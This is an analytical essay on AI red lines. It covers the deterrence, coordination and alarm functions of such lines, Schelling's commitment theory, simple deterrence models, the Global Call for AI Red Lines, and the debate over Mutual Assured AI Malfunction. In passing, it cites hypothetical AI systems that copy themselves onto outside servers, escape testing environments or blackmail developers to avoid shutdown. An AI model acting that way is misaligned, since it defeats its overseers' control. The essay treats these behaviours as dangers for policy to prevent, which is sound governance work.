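# The deterrent, coordinating and alarm functions of AI red lines, and which survive an unanswered crossing

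## What an AI red line is and when a crossing goes unanswered

An AI red line is a publicly stated limit on what AI systems may be capable of, what they may do, or what people may use them for. Its issuer presents it as one that must hold in all circumstances, unlike an ordinary rule, which allows exceptions and trade-offs. Governments, companies, international bodies and campaigns have announced or proposed red lines on subjects including launching nuclear weapons, scoring citizens by their behaviour, and AI systems copying themselves without permission.

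People who propose red lines hope they will serve three functions. One is deterrence, in which anyone thinking of crossing the line holds back for fear of the response. Another is coordination, since a line can give rival developers or rival states a shared place to stop. A line can also serve as an alarm, so that the public takes a crossing as evidence that danger has grown and as a reason to act. Whether a line has failed after an unanswered crossing depends on the function, because each function relies on different people holding a different belief.

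### The parts of a red line

In a hypothetical example of a complete red line, five governments jointly announce that no company may release an AI model that, in a standard test, copies itself onto an outside server without human help. Any company that does so loses access to their markets for a year, starting within thirty days of the release.

The condition is the release of a model that succeeds in the copying test. The line binds companies that develop models. The five governments issue it, and the announced response is the year's exclusion. The audience includes the companies, other governments, investors and voters, all of whom may change their plans or opinions because of the line. A government that kept the same limit secret could still punish a company for breaching it, but nobody would hold back, stop or become alarmed because of a limit they had never heard of.

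Real lines often lack one or more of these parts. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to stay switched on, "is AI that is too powerful". That is a recognisable condition with a very large audience, but it binds nobody and specifies no response. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Türk also asked "where is the action?" on AI governance in general, and called on the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines.

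The condition usually gives drafters the most trouble. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the task as setting one boundary below which a behaviour is clearly acceptable and another above which it clearly is not, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. This works fairly well for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable action, but badly for "power-seeking", because a system that asks for more computing power may only be doing the job its user gave it. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of the Forum's council on AI ask that a line be clear, obviously justified and universal. They concede that a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is not clear enough, since whether advice is useful depends on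 how much the user already knows. Existing thresholds have the same weakness. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to phrases such as "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which describe a real worry but give no quantity that an enforcer could apply consistently.

### Capabilities, behaviour, uses and conduct

Lines on a single subject can limit quite different things. For self-copying there are at least these versions:

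- A capability line: no model may be able to copy itself onto an outside server.
- A behaviour line: no model may in fact copy itself there without permission.
- A use line: nobody may use a model to spread copies through other people's computers.
- A conduct line: no developer may release a model before testing whether it can copy itself.

Use lines and conduct lines concern acts. Someone deciding whether to spread the copies or skip the test can know the rule, weigh the penalty and decide against it. A capability line concerns an event. A model may turn out to have an ability that its developer never sought and learns of only from a test, when the model already exists. Behaviour lines can also concern events, such as a model copying itself when nobody chose that it should. In these cases a threat can influence the developer only indirectly, as a reason to test earlier, train more cautiously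 or stop sooner. Whether the event happens still depends partly on luck, however careful the developer is.

The two kinds of line also call for different responses when they are crossed. A court can punish someone who puts AI to a forbidden use, but punishing a developer whose model has shown a forbidden capability doesn't remove the capability. It is more useful to contain it by securing the model, withholding it from release or halting further training. The World Economic Forum's contributors accordingly expect governments to enforce use lines mostly through penalties after the fact, and behaviour lines partly through design requirements beforehand. The article on the OECD's site goes further, arguing that fines and liability cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control. That is a little too strong, since fear of fines for smaller breaches gives a developer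 a reason to be careful in general, but a penalty cannot undo an irreversible loss.

Most existing AI law regulates acts rather than capabilities. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer, including the European Union. It finds that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". It excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models, so its findings describe the law in places that receive the technology.

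One way around the difficulty is to define the crossing as something a company chooses to do. The five governments' line includes a capability in its condition, but it forbids a release, which is a company's decision. Experts who met in London in December 2025 discussed the same approach. According to The Future Society's report on the meeting, *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the 76 participants discussed barring the release of any system that can shift beliefs on a scale that threatens its users' autonomy. They also discussed a ban on models that coordinate with each other in hidden codes, which is a behaviour line, and a rule that developers deny advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on, which is a conduct line. Participants warned that any threshold for AI systems that improve themselves would look arbitrary, because improvement is continuous and AI already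 helps to build AI. They wanted capability triggers for slowing or stopping development, but these were, in the report's words, "yet to be defined".

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent attempt to get governments to adopt such limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced at a high-level UN meeting on 22 September 2025. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), the governance non-profit The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley organised it. In their launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories. The campaign's website now gives figures of over 300 and over 90. Senior staff of OpenAI,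 Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the three companies' chief executives did not (Transformer, *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*).

The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to ensure that the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not say what the lines should be, but the campaign's website offers examples, including bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI, on AI systems that generate sexual images of children, and on systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. The organisers say they endorse no specific line and leave the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. They sort the examples into uses and behaviours, though several of the "behaviours" are rules for developers, such as the ban on developing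 systems that nobody can immediately switch off. To enforce the lines, they envisage a treaty, national regulators with powers to license and penalise, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Measured against the five parts, the Call has an audience, names governments as its preferred issuers, and sketches a kind of response. It does not state a condition, and without one it is unclear whom the line binds. The Call demands red lines but does not set one. This vagueness probably helped the organisers assemble so broad a list of names, since signatories could agree that limits were necessary without agreeing where to put them.

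The Call builds on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. According to Jackson and colleagues, 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement there, and 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The developers pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would count as intolerable unless they adequately reduced those risks. Companies have since published frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which specified measures must apply.

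As of late November 2026, governments were not close to meeting the Call's deadline. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That year would end almost eleven months after the Call's deadline. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports a more modest request, that states "begin discussions". His framework would bring together safety tests, standards and incident reports, which is quite different from a list of prohibitions. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

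In their answers to common questions, the organisers had also suggested a less demanding outcome for the end of 2026. Either the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states could launch treaty negotiations in a joint ministerial statement. The General Assembly's Second Committee did pass a resolution on AI in November, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, but it was a Russian draft about access to the technology and the danger of monopoly, and it expressly excluded military uses, as CNews reports in *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which the French president Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November, comes closer to the joint statement. Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it by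 the time of the Bridgetown summit. In it, developers promise to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut down their models, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gives neither a timetable nor sanctions. CeSIA, which had co-organised the Global Call, complained that the text lacks means of enforcement, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

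Talks on particular lines went no better. States meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to keep discussing autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's examples, until 2028, but they did not commit to binding rules. One reason, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), is that the forum decides by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement. Transformer had predicted in September 2025 that American opposition would keep the Global Call from changing much. A year later, President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In a partial exception, Trump and the Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with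 AI, according to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement.

### When a crossing goes unanswered

A crossing is an event that meets a red line's stated condition. It goes unanswered when the response that the issuer announced, or that people commonly expected, does not come. The definition includes common expectation because many issuers announce no response, even though their audience expects one. If 2026 ends without an agreement, governments will have ignored the Call's request, but nobody will have crossed a red line by missing the deadline, because the Call states no condition that an event could meet.

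Suppose a company releases a model that copied itself onto an outside server in the five governments' test. If the governments shut the company out of their markets within thirty days, they have given the promised response, even if the company had calculated that the release was worth the exclusion. If they impose a fine instead, they have given a weaker response, but the company has still paid for the crossing, and other companies have learned roughly how much they would pay. If they only issue a statement of grave concern, they have left the crossing unanswered, because they had announced an exclusion and the statement does the company no harm. The same statement would be the full response on a line whose issuer had promised only a public rebuke.

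The company may also deny that it crossed the line. It might argue that the testers had left a password where the model could find it and that nobody would run a real server so carelessly. While the governments run a second test, the audience sees a crossing that is still in dispute. Vague conditions make such disputes more likely, which suits an issuer who would rather not act. If the second test confirms the first and the governments still do nothing, the crossing has gone unanswered.

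The governments may instead move the line before the release. For example, they could amend the test a month earlier so that a model crosses the line only if it copies itself onto ten servers. A model that copies itself onto one server would then not cross the line. Observers may doubt the governments' resolve as much as if the governments had stayed silent after a crossing, but no crossing will have occurred.

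The thirty-day deadline makes it easy to tell when the five governments have failed to respond. Most red lines have no deadline, so a slow investigation can look like inaction for months, and different observers will stop expecting a response at different times. The governments might also respond in private, for instance by threatening the company's licences. The company would then know that its crossing had consequences, but its competitors and the public would not, so to them the crossing would seem unanswered.

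### Who must believe what

Each function of a red line works through somebody's beliefs, so it matters what an audience can see. For deterrence, the would-be crosser must expect a response harmful enough to outweigh the gain from crossing. The economist Thomas Schelling asked how an issuer could commit itself so that others would expect such a response. For coordination, each rival must expect the others to stop. They need not fear punishment if the line is what Schelling called a focal point, an option that stands out to all of them and that each expects the others to choose. For alarm, the public must hear of the crossing and take it as a sign of danger, which requires some trust that the line's condition tracks the danger.

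The Global Call's organisers rely on all of these beliefs. They want national regulators to impose severe penalties. They argue that a treaty would prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies move to the country with the weakest rules. One signatory, the British peer Tim Clement-Jones, calls the matter "a major wake up call" for policymakers and developers.

Under the five governments' line, some of the beliefs can hold without the others. Suppose two companies lead the market and the governments have recently shut out another firm under a similar rule. Both companies expect the same treatment, so neither releases a self-copying model. But each keeps one ready because it expects the other to release on the day the threat lapses, and voters who have never heard of the copying test would care little about a crossing. In this case the line deters the companies but doesn't coordinate them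 or serve as an alarm.

In a variant of this case, hospitals and banks in all five countries have come to depend on both companies' models, and nobody believes the governments would exclude either company. But both companies fear a race to release self-copying models, and each has seen the other delay a product at this same test. Each expects the other to stop there again, so both stop without any credible threat.

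The alarm can also work without deterrence or coordination. Suppose neither company fears a response or trusts its rival, and one of them releases a model that can copy itself. Because scientists have explained in the newspapers for years that nobody may be able to switch off such a model, the release leads the evening news.

In each version, the company releases the model and the governments stay silent. Their silence is direct evidence only about whether a company that crosses the line will be punished. A rival who never counted on the governments learns more from the release than from the silence, because the release shows that the other company did not stop. A voter has to guess why the governments kept quiet. They may have examined the model and found it harmless, or their hospitals may have needed it.

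## How a red line deters by threatening a response

A company that has built a self-copying model must guess whether the five governments would shut it out of their markets for a year. The exclusion would also hurt the governments, since their hospitals and banks would lose a supplier. If the company expects them to back down, the line will not deter it. Much of Schelling's work on threats is about how an issuer can change this expectation.

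### Why an announcement is not enough

Some threats only tell the other side what the issuer would want to do anyway. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does. This threat is easy to believe because the firm will usually want to follow a competitor's cut. It is harder to believe a union that threatens a costly strike over a raise of a few cents. The union hopes to win the raise by the threat alone, and the employer can work out in advance that if it refuses, the strike may cost the union more than the raise is worth.

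The governments' exclusion of the company is closer to the strike. By the time they impose it, the company has released the model, and copies may be running on servers that no government can find. Excluding the company would not recover those copies. It would mainly warn other companies, and it would harm the governments' own hospitals and banks.

Repeating a threat more loudly does little to make it believable. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. Washington could sincerely promise to defend both, but a government that intended to stay out could make the same promise about France, and even sincere governments have changed their minds when they had to act.

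### Giving up options

Schelling's remedy is for the issuer to change its own situation so that backing down would leave it worse off than responding. In his simplest example, a man wants to buy a house for $16,000, but the seller knows it is worth $20,000 to him. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At any higher price the house would now cost him over $21,000, more than it is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can only take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer gains by giving up his freedom to pay more.

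Schelling himself points out a weakness in the trick. The seller can offer the third person a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and the third person will be tempted because he earns nothing if the sale falls through. The strength of a commitment therefore rests with the people who could cancel it. It is stronger if they are hard to reach, or if their own livelihood depends on never renegotiating.

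Governments have similar devices. A negotiator cannot give way, even if he wants to, when his legislature has fixed his position by law and will not meet again in time to change it. A government can also stake its reputation on a threat, because people who see it back down will doubt its other threats. Staking a reputation works only if both the threat and the response are public.

A trip-wire is an arrangement that draws the issuer in automatically once somebody crosses. The example in *The Art of Commitment* is the garrison of West Berlin, where about 7,000 American soldiers faced an army they could not have stopped. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote, and their deaths would have made it almost impossible for Washington to stay out of the war. The five governments could create a milder trip-wire by passing laws under which the exclusion takes effect on the thirtieth day unless all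 five legislatures vote to stop it. Officials would then carry out the threat by doing nothing, whereas an ordinary announcement would require the five governments to act together, which they could fail to do in many ways.

The wording of a red line matters as much as the machinery behind it. The West was firmly committed to defending West Berlin but only vaguely committed to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, Western governments concluded that their obligations did not require them to use force against it, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this. If an issuer leaves the limit vague, both sides will want to interpret it in a way that makes a response unnecessary when the time comes to decide. A phrase like "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon leaves them plenty of room to do so.

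Schelling therefore advises attaching threats to acts that everyone can see, even if those acts do no harm in themselves. For example, a law can penalise carrying a weapon instead of using it. He also suggests splitting a large threat into small ones. A man who wants to kick a dog should face a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it, because small punishments are easier to believe in and he will expect the rest after the first few. The issuer of an AI red line could likewise penalise skipped tests, unreported training runs or purchases of computing power, and keep the year's exclusion for the release itself.

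All of these devices carry a risk for the issuer. If the copying test is faulty, an automatic exclusion will punish a company that did nothing wrong, and officials will have given up the power to prevent it.

### The condition for deterrence

Expected value gives a simple condition for when a threat deters. Let *b* be what the crosser gains by crossing, compared with staying back. Let *c* be the cost that the response would impose, *d* the probability that the issuer detects the crossing, and *r* the probability that the issuer responds once it has detected it. A crosser who cares only about average gains and losses will stay back when

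*d* × *r* × *c* > *b*.

Suppose that releasing the self-copying model would earn the company 10 billion dollars, that a year's exclusion would cost it 40 billion, and that the governments have an 80% chance of detecting the self-copying. If *r* is the chance, in the company's estimate, that they respond after detecting it, the expected cost of exclusion is 0.8 × 40 × *r*, or 32*r* billion dollars. This exceeds the 10 billion gain when *r* is greater than 0.3125, so the company can be better off obeying even if it thinks the governments will probably back down. If it puts *r* at 0.25, the expected cost is 8 billion and it releases the model.

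Deterrence depends on the company's own estimates of the probabilities. Governments that are privately determined to respond will not deter a company that thinks they are bluffing. If the probability of detection, *d*, is 0.25 or less, even a certain response will not deter, because the expected cost cannot exceed 10 billion. The gain, *b*, can also rise while the threat stays the same, for example if not crossing the line means losing customers to a rival that is about to release a similar model.

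A bigger penalty may not make up for low credibility, because it can lower credibility further. With *c* at 400 billion, *r* needs to exceed only about 0.03. But Schelling argued that a threat is too large only if its size makes it hard to believe, as with a long prison sentence for overtime parking. A ten-year exclusion would do ten times the damage to the company, but it would also do far more damage to the hospitals, so the company might reasonably conclude that the governments would never go through with it.

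The inequality also assumes that a company will not be punished if it obeys. In *The Art of Commitment* Schelling insists that every threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only someone who believes that he will not be shot if he stops. Schelling sometimes relied on a vague threat of his anger to keep his children in order. When one child pointed out to another that "Daddy's mad already", the threat lost all its force.

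Now suppose that a company that obeys the line still has a 10% chance of exclusion, perhaps because the copying test gives false alarms or because a minister wants to look tough. Obeying costs it 0.1 × 40, or 4 billion, on average. Crossing still gains it 10 billion and costs it 32*r*. The company stays back only if 32*r* is greater than 14, so *r* must now exceed 0.4375 instead of 0.3125. If the chance of undeserved punishment is *q*, the general condition is

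(*d* × *r* − *q*) × *c* > *b*.

A larger penalty cannot fully make up for a weak assurance, because it also makes obedience more dangerous. In this example, *r* must exceed *q*/*d*, or 0.125, however severe the exclusion. If *q* reaches 0.55, no degree of credibility is enough. An issuer can therefore strengthen deterrence without threatening a larger penalty, by making its tests more reliable or letting companies appeal before the exclusion begins.

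In ordinary deterrence, the assurance offered to those who comply grows stronger over time. Each month that a company stays behind the red line and the governments leave it alone is evidence that complying keeps it from being punished.

### When the capability already exists

The threats described so far are meant to keep the other side from starting something. Schelling coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make someone act, stop or undo something. He explains how this differs from deterrence with two cars. If I park mine across your path, I can wait, and you decide whether we collide. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me fast enough that I believe you cannot stop, while still leaving me time to get out of the way.

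Someone who makes a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely, and hopes to, while someone who wants to compel an action must usually move first and set a deadline. "There has to be a deadline, otherwise tomorrow never comes," Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment*. If the deadline is too soon, the other side cannot comply, and if it is too far off, the other side does not need to. The side doing the compelling often has to keep up the pressure until the other gives in, so it must choose pressure that it can itself bear for that long.

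A government that forbids a company to train a model able to design a pathogen is trying to deter. Once the model exists, a demand to delete it is compellence. So is a demand to stop a training run already under way, although Schelling regards halting a continuing activity as a mixed case, because "stop" is at least a clear instruction. If the company simply doesn't delete the model, no new event obliges the government to respond, so the government has to choose when to act. Capability lines will often leave a government in this position, since developers can cross them by accident.

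The government must also decide how much the company has to undo. The company could delete the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work. But it might keep a copy, and its researchers would still remember how they made it. If compliance means lasting good behaviour, Schelling says, the issuer needs some pledge or hostage, or a threat that it can repeat. The company in turn needs to believe that more demands will not follow once it deletes the model. It will also find compliance more embarrassing than quiet restraint, because deleting a model under pressure is visibly giving in, while a company that never trained one can say it never wanted to.

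The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows an issuer forced to move from deterrence to compellence. The United States had warned the Soviet Union not to install offensive weapons in Cuba, but the Soviet Union installed them anyway. The missiles could then stay in place unless President Kennedy acted. He chose a naval blockade. It could not remove the missiles, but once the ships were in place, the Soviet government had about two days to decide whether its freighters would turn round or risk a clash. Schelling judged that Kennedy was lucky to find a compellent threat that worked so much like a deterrent one.

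A government facing a finished AI model could similarly suspend the company's access to rented computing power from a fixed date and restore it once inspectors confirm that the model has been deleted. But deletion is harder to verify than the removal of missiles from Cuba, which Washington could watch, because nobody can track every copy of a file. The government may therefore do better to deter the next harmful step, such as releasing the model or selling it abroad.

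### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, applies deterrence to rival states. It describes a situation in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

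The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone might be able to disarm everyone else, and a state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone, itself included. Rivals would therefore see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would prefer sabotage to waiting. They could bribe insiders, corrupt training data, launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or, at the extreme, use missiles. Moving the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, cost hundreds of billions of dollars and still not keep out hackers.

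On this account, the threat needs little of what Schelling described for making threats credible, because a state that sabotages a dangerous project before completion protects itself, much as the firm does by matching a price cut. This gives MAIM an advantage over the five governments' exclusion, which comes after the release and repairs none of the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues even claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, who need only recognise it. They have less faith in a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

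They do think states would have to maintain the arrangement. Each should make clear which steps it might take, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so that a rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. States should also build large data centres away from cities and accept inspections that distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services. The inspections would provide the assurance Schelling asked for, since a state that runs only ordinary services needs reason to think its rivals will leave them alone.

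Within weeks, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, published a detailed critique, *Refining MAIM* (2025). It sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. One, that the cost of the threat must outweigh the potential net gains, roughly states the inequality in words. The deterrer must also be able to monitor the line, which corresponds to *d*, and must have a credible capability and a credible will to respond, which together determine *r*. The inequality takes the other three conditions for granted. The unwanted result must be reachable only by crossing the line, the deterrer must communicate the line clearly, and the other side must be weighing costs and benefits.

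#### The line

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at the point where thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, so a state could approach the line without taking any single step that justifies an attack. Developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do or what later modifications will add, and foreign spies know even less. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish breaches that it could not detect without the inspections.

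Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that on most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. If it proved too fast, states could use inspections to enforce earlier lines. They agree that a threshold as empty as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be useless, but they deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have never specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

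The power grid is weaker evidence than it looks. Schelling noted that when a deterrent threat appears to have worked, the other side can always say it never intended to attack, and no one can be sure. An attacker also knows when it is shutting down a country's electricity, whereas a developer that hands a little more of its research to AI each month may not know when it has gone too far. Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better answer when they suggest that rival governments keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments, since this could make a vague line clearer as the technology changes.

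#### The threat and the stakes

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. Engineers who discover that someone has corrupted a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the AI war games that MIRI's essay draws on, even missile strikes had not yet halted development, though MIRI admits that the sample is small.

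MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, the threat to make an act fail, rather than deterrence by punishment, the threat to make an act not worth it even if it succeeds. Suppose a state would spend 2 units on an AI project that is worth 10 if it works, and that rivals can ruin the project with probability *p*. The state will go ahead if (1 − *p*) × 10 is greater than 2, so the threat of sabotage deters it only if *p* exceeds 0.8. If success is worth 1,000 to the state, *p* must exceed 0.998. MIRI similarly argues that a state that believes its survival or world dominance is at stake will not stop because of a probable delay. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten targets beyond the project, which would increase the risk of war.

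According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues raised a related objection, that a state which gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. The threat would push the state towards less dangerous methods and make it spend money on protection, and if it refused all talks, its rivals would learn something about its intentions. These benefits are real, but they only slow and steer a race. Hendrycks and Khoja add that in practice no state would race at all costs against such a response, but this assumes that the response would be robust, which MIRI's evidence challenges. MIRI also asks why nobody has yet seen states threaten or carry out sabotage to stop AI progress. One possible reason is that no project has seemed dangerous enough,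 but the lack of such cases does count against the claim that MAIM is already in force.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics who warn of war are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other even without MAIM. They are right about the temptation, but this does not show that a ladder of escalating sabotage would keep it under control. Sabotaging a project that has already begun is an attempt to make a rival stop, so it has the problems of compellence. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Gavin (2026) recalls that Schelling's ideas about graduated pressure inspired the bombing of North Vietnam, which Gavin calls one of the most tragic operations in American military history. He also quotes the American official Paul Nitze, who objected to Schelling's proposal to use a few nuclear weapons as a signal. If one side used three,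 the other might use six and the first would reply with twelve, until somebody decided to stop signalling and strike first. Cyberattacks are far less destructive, but a state whose data centre fails may be just as unsure whether it has received a warning or the first attack of a war.

Part of the trouble is that the state building the AI cannot give a convincing assurance of its own. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that preventive war becomes particularly plausible when a state cannot credibly commit not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say that Russia would not be reassured by American promises to use superintelligence peacefully.

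MIRI itself suggests drawing the lines much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. This follows Schelling's advice about punishing steps towards the dog. Crossings would be easier to detect, because chip factories and large data centres are easier to see than a change in how a laboratory organises its research, and rivals would have longer to respond. But the lines would also block a great deal of harmless and useful AI, which makes either superpower less likely to accept them.

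### A company's line on itself

When a company publishes a capability threshold and says that it will stop training if a model reaches it, the company is threatening itself. The inequality then implies that the threat by itself adds nothing to any other reasons the company has for caution. Once the company has crossed its line and has the 10 billion within reach, any cost it imposes on itself is only a loss, and it knows this before it crosses.

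A red line that a company sets for itself is better understood as a promise to other people. Schelling remarks that one of the legal privileges of a corporation is the "right" to be sued, which lets it make promises that others can rely on. A company could use this right by writing its threshold into contracts with customers, who could then claim damages if it crossed the line. It could also deposit $40 billion with an outside body that would keep the money after a crossing. The cost *c* would then be real, and someone else would decide whether to impose it.

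The deposit has the same weakness as the house buyer's bet. If the company obeys its line, the outside body earns nothing. The company can therefore offer to pay it 5 billion to cancel the arrangement, then release the model and keep the other 5 billion of its gain. Both would profit, and the public would lose its protection. The deposit works only if the body holding it would refuse such an offer, for instance because it is a regulator whose officials would go to prison for accepting. Outsiders must also be able to tell whether the company has crossed the line. If the company designs the tests, runs them and reports the results, it largely controls *d*.

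However, a company is made up of many people, and some of them can deter others. Schelling mentions a Yale rule that protected instructors from students' threats by stopping them from changing a grade once it was on record, and time locks that keep bank staff from opening a vault for a robber. A board could likewise give a safety committee sole power to approve releases and threaten to dismiss any manager who bypassed it. That threat would be credible to managers, but the arrangement would deter the board much less, because the board could abolish the committee the following week unless the company's charter or the law prevented it.

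## What an unanswered crossing does to the threat

Suppose the company releases its self-copying model and the five governments do nothing. An exclusion would not have brought the copies back, but failing to impose one could still weaken the governments' other threats. Schelling argued that failing to carry out one threat weakens an issuer's others, including threats about different places and subjects. Political scientists have disputed this for decades, so it remains unsettled whether an unanswered crossing damages only the line that was crossed or the issuer's other lines too.

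### Why commitments depend on each other

In *The Art of Commitment* Schelling calls commitments interdependent. His argument has four premises, some of which he leaves implicit:

1. Nobody can observe directly whether a government would carry out a threat, so its adversaries judge by what it has done.
2. The same government stands behind all of its threats, so if it fails to respond in one place, adversaries will expect less of it elsewhere.
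3. Adversaries who expect less will attempt more.
4. The government can foresee all this, and its adversaries know that it can.

A government therefore has a reason to respond even when what it is defending isn't worth a fight, and adversaries will expect it to. Schelling explained the American commitment to West Berlin this way. If the Soviets scared the Americans out of the city, the Soviets would stop believing American threats about other places. He wrote that it would be bad for Europeans or Latin Americans to think the United States cowardly, but far worse for Soviet leaders to think so, because the threats were meant to deter them.

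Schelling illustrates the argument with California. If the United States let the Soviet Union take the state, it could not persuade the Soviets that Oregon, Florida or Maine was still off limits. If it then attacked in full force when they reached for Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", Schelling writes, because the Americans had virtually told them they could have Texas. An unanswered crossing can therefore invite another, and if the issuer responds to that one, the crosser faces a punishment it had good reason not to expect.

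Something similar may have happened in Korea. Early in 1950 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, described a defence perimeter that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war. Schelling thought the communist side had miscalculated, though he knew of no decisive evidence that Acheson's speech was the reason. President Truman defended the intervention with an argument like Schelling's, saying that a failure to respond "would be an open invitation to new acts of aggression ..." (quoted in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, *Revisiting Reputation*, 2015).

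The Berlin Wall shows that failing to act on even a half-commitment does damage. Some people expected the West to act when the wall went up, and some believed that it ought to. "We did not, and it cost us something," Schelling wrote. The wall would have been less embarrassing if nobody had expected action. Western diplomats argued afterwards that the Soviets had taken nothing that rightfully belonged to the West, but did not fully persuade people. Schelling thought that such statements could never work well, because a commitment is worthless from the start if whoever made it can cancel it with a few words. If Washington had known that a wall might come and had planned to let it stand, it would have done better to prepare people beforehand.

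Likewise, if the five governments do not intend to shut out a company that fails the copying test, they will lose less by withdrawing the threat before a release than by explaining afterwards why they did not carry it out. The drawback of withdrawing it is that every company will then know it may go ahead.

### How far expectations fall

Schelling's argument depends mostly on his second premise. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo remark that deterrence theorists assumed this premise more than they argued for it. A small model shows how much the argument depends on it.

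Suppose companies believe that the governments are either firm, responding to 90% of crossings, or soft, responding to 10%. At first the companies consider both equally likely, so they expect a response with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The company in the earlier example would not cross the line as long as it put this probability above 0.3125, so for now the line deters it.

Then another company crosses and the governments stay silent. Firm governments stay silent 10% of the time and soft ones 90% of the time. The probability that these governments are firm falls to

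(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.

After one silence, the expected response to the next crossing is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. This is well below 0.3125, so the line no longer deters. A second silence would lower the expected response only to about 0.11, because companies would already think the governments are probably soft. If the governments responded to the second crossing instead, the expected response would return to 0.5, since in this model one response cancels one silence.

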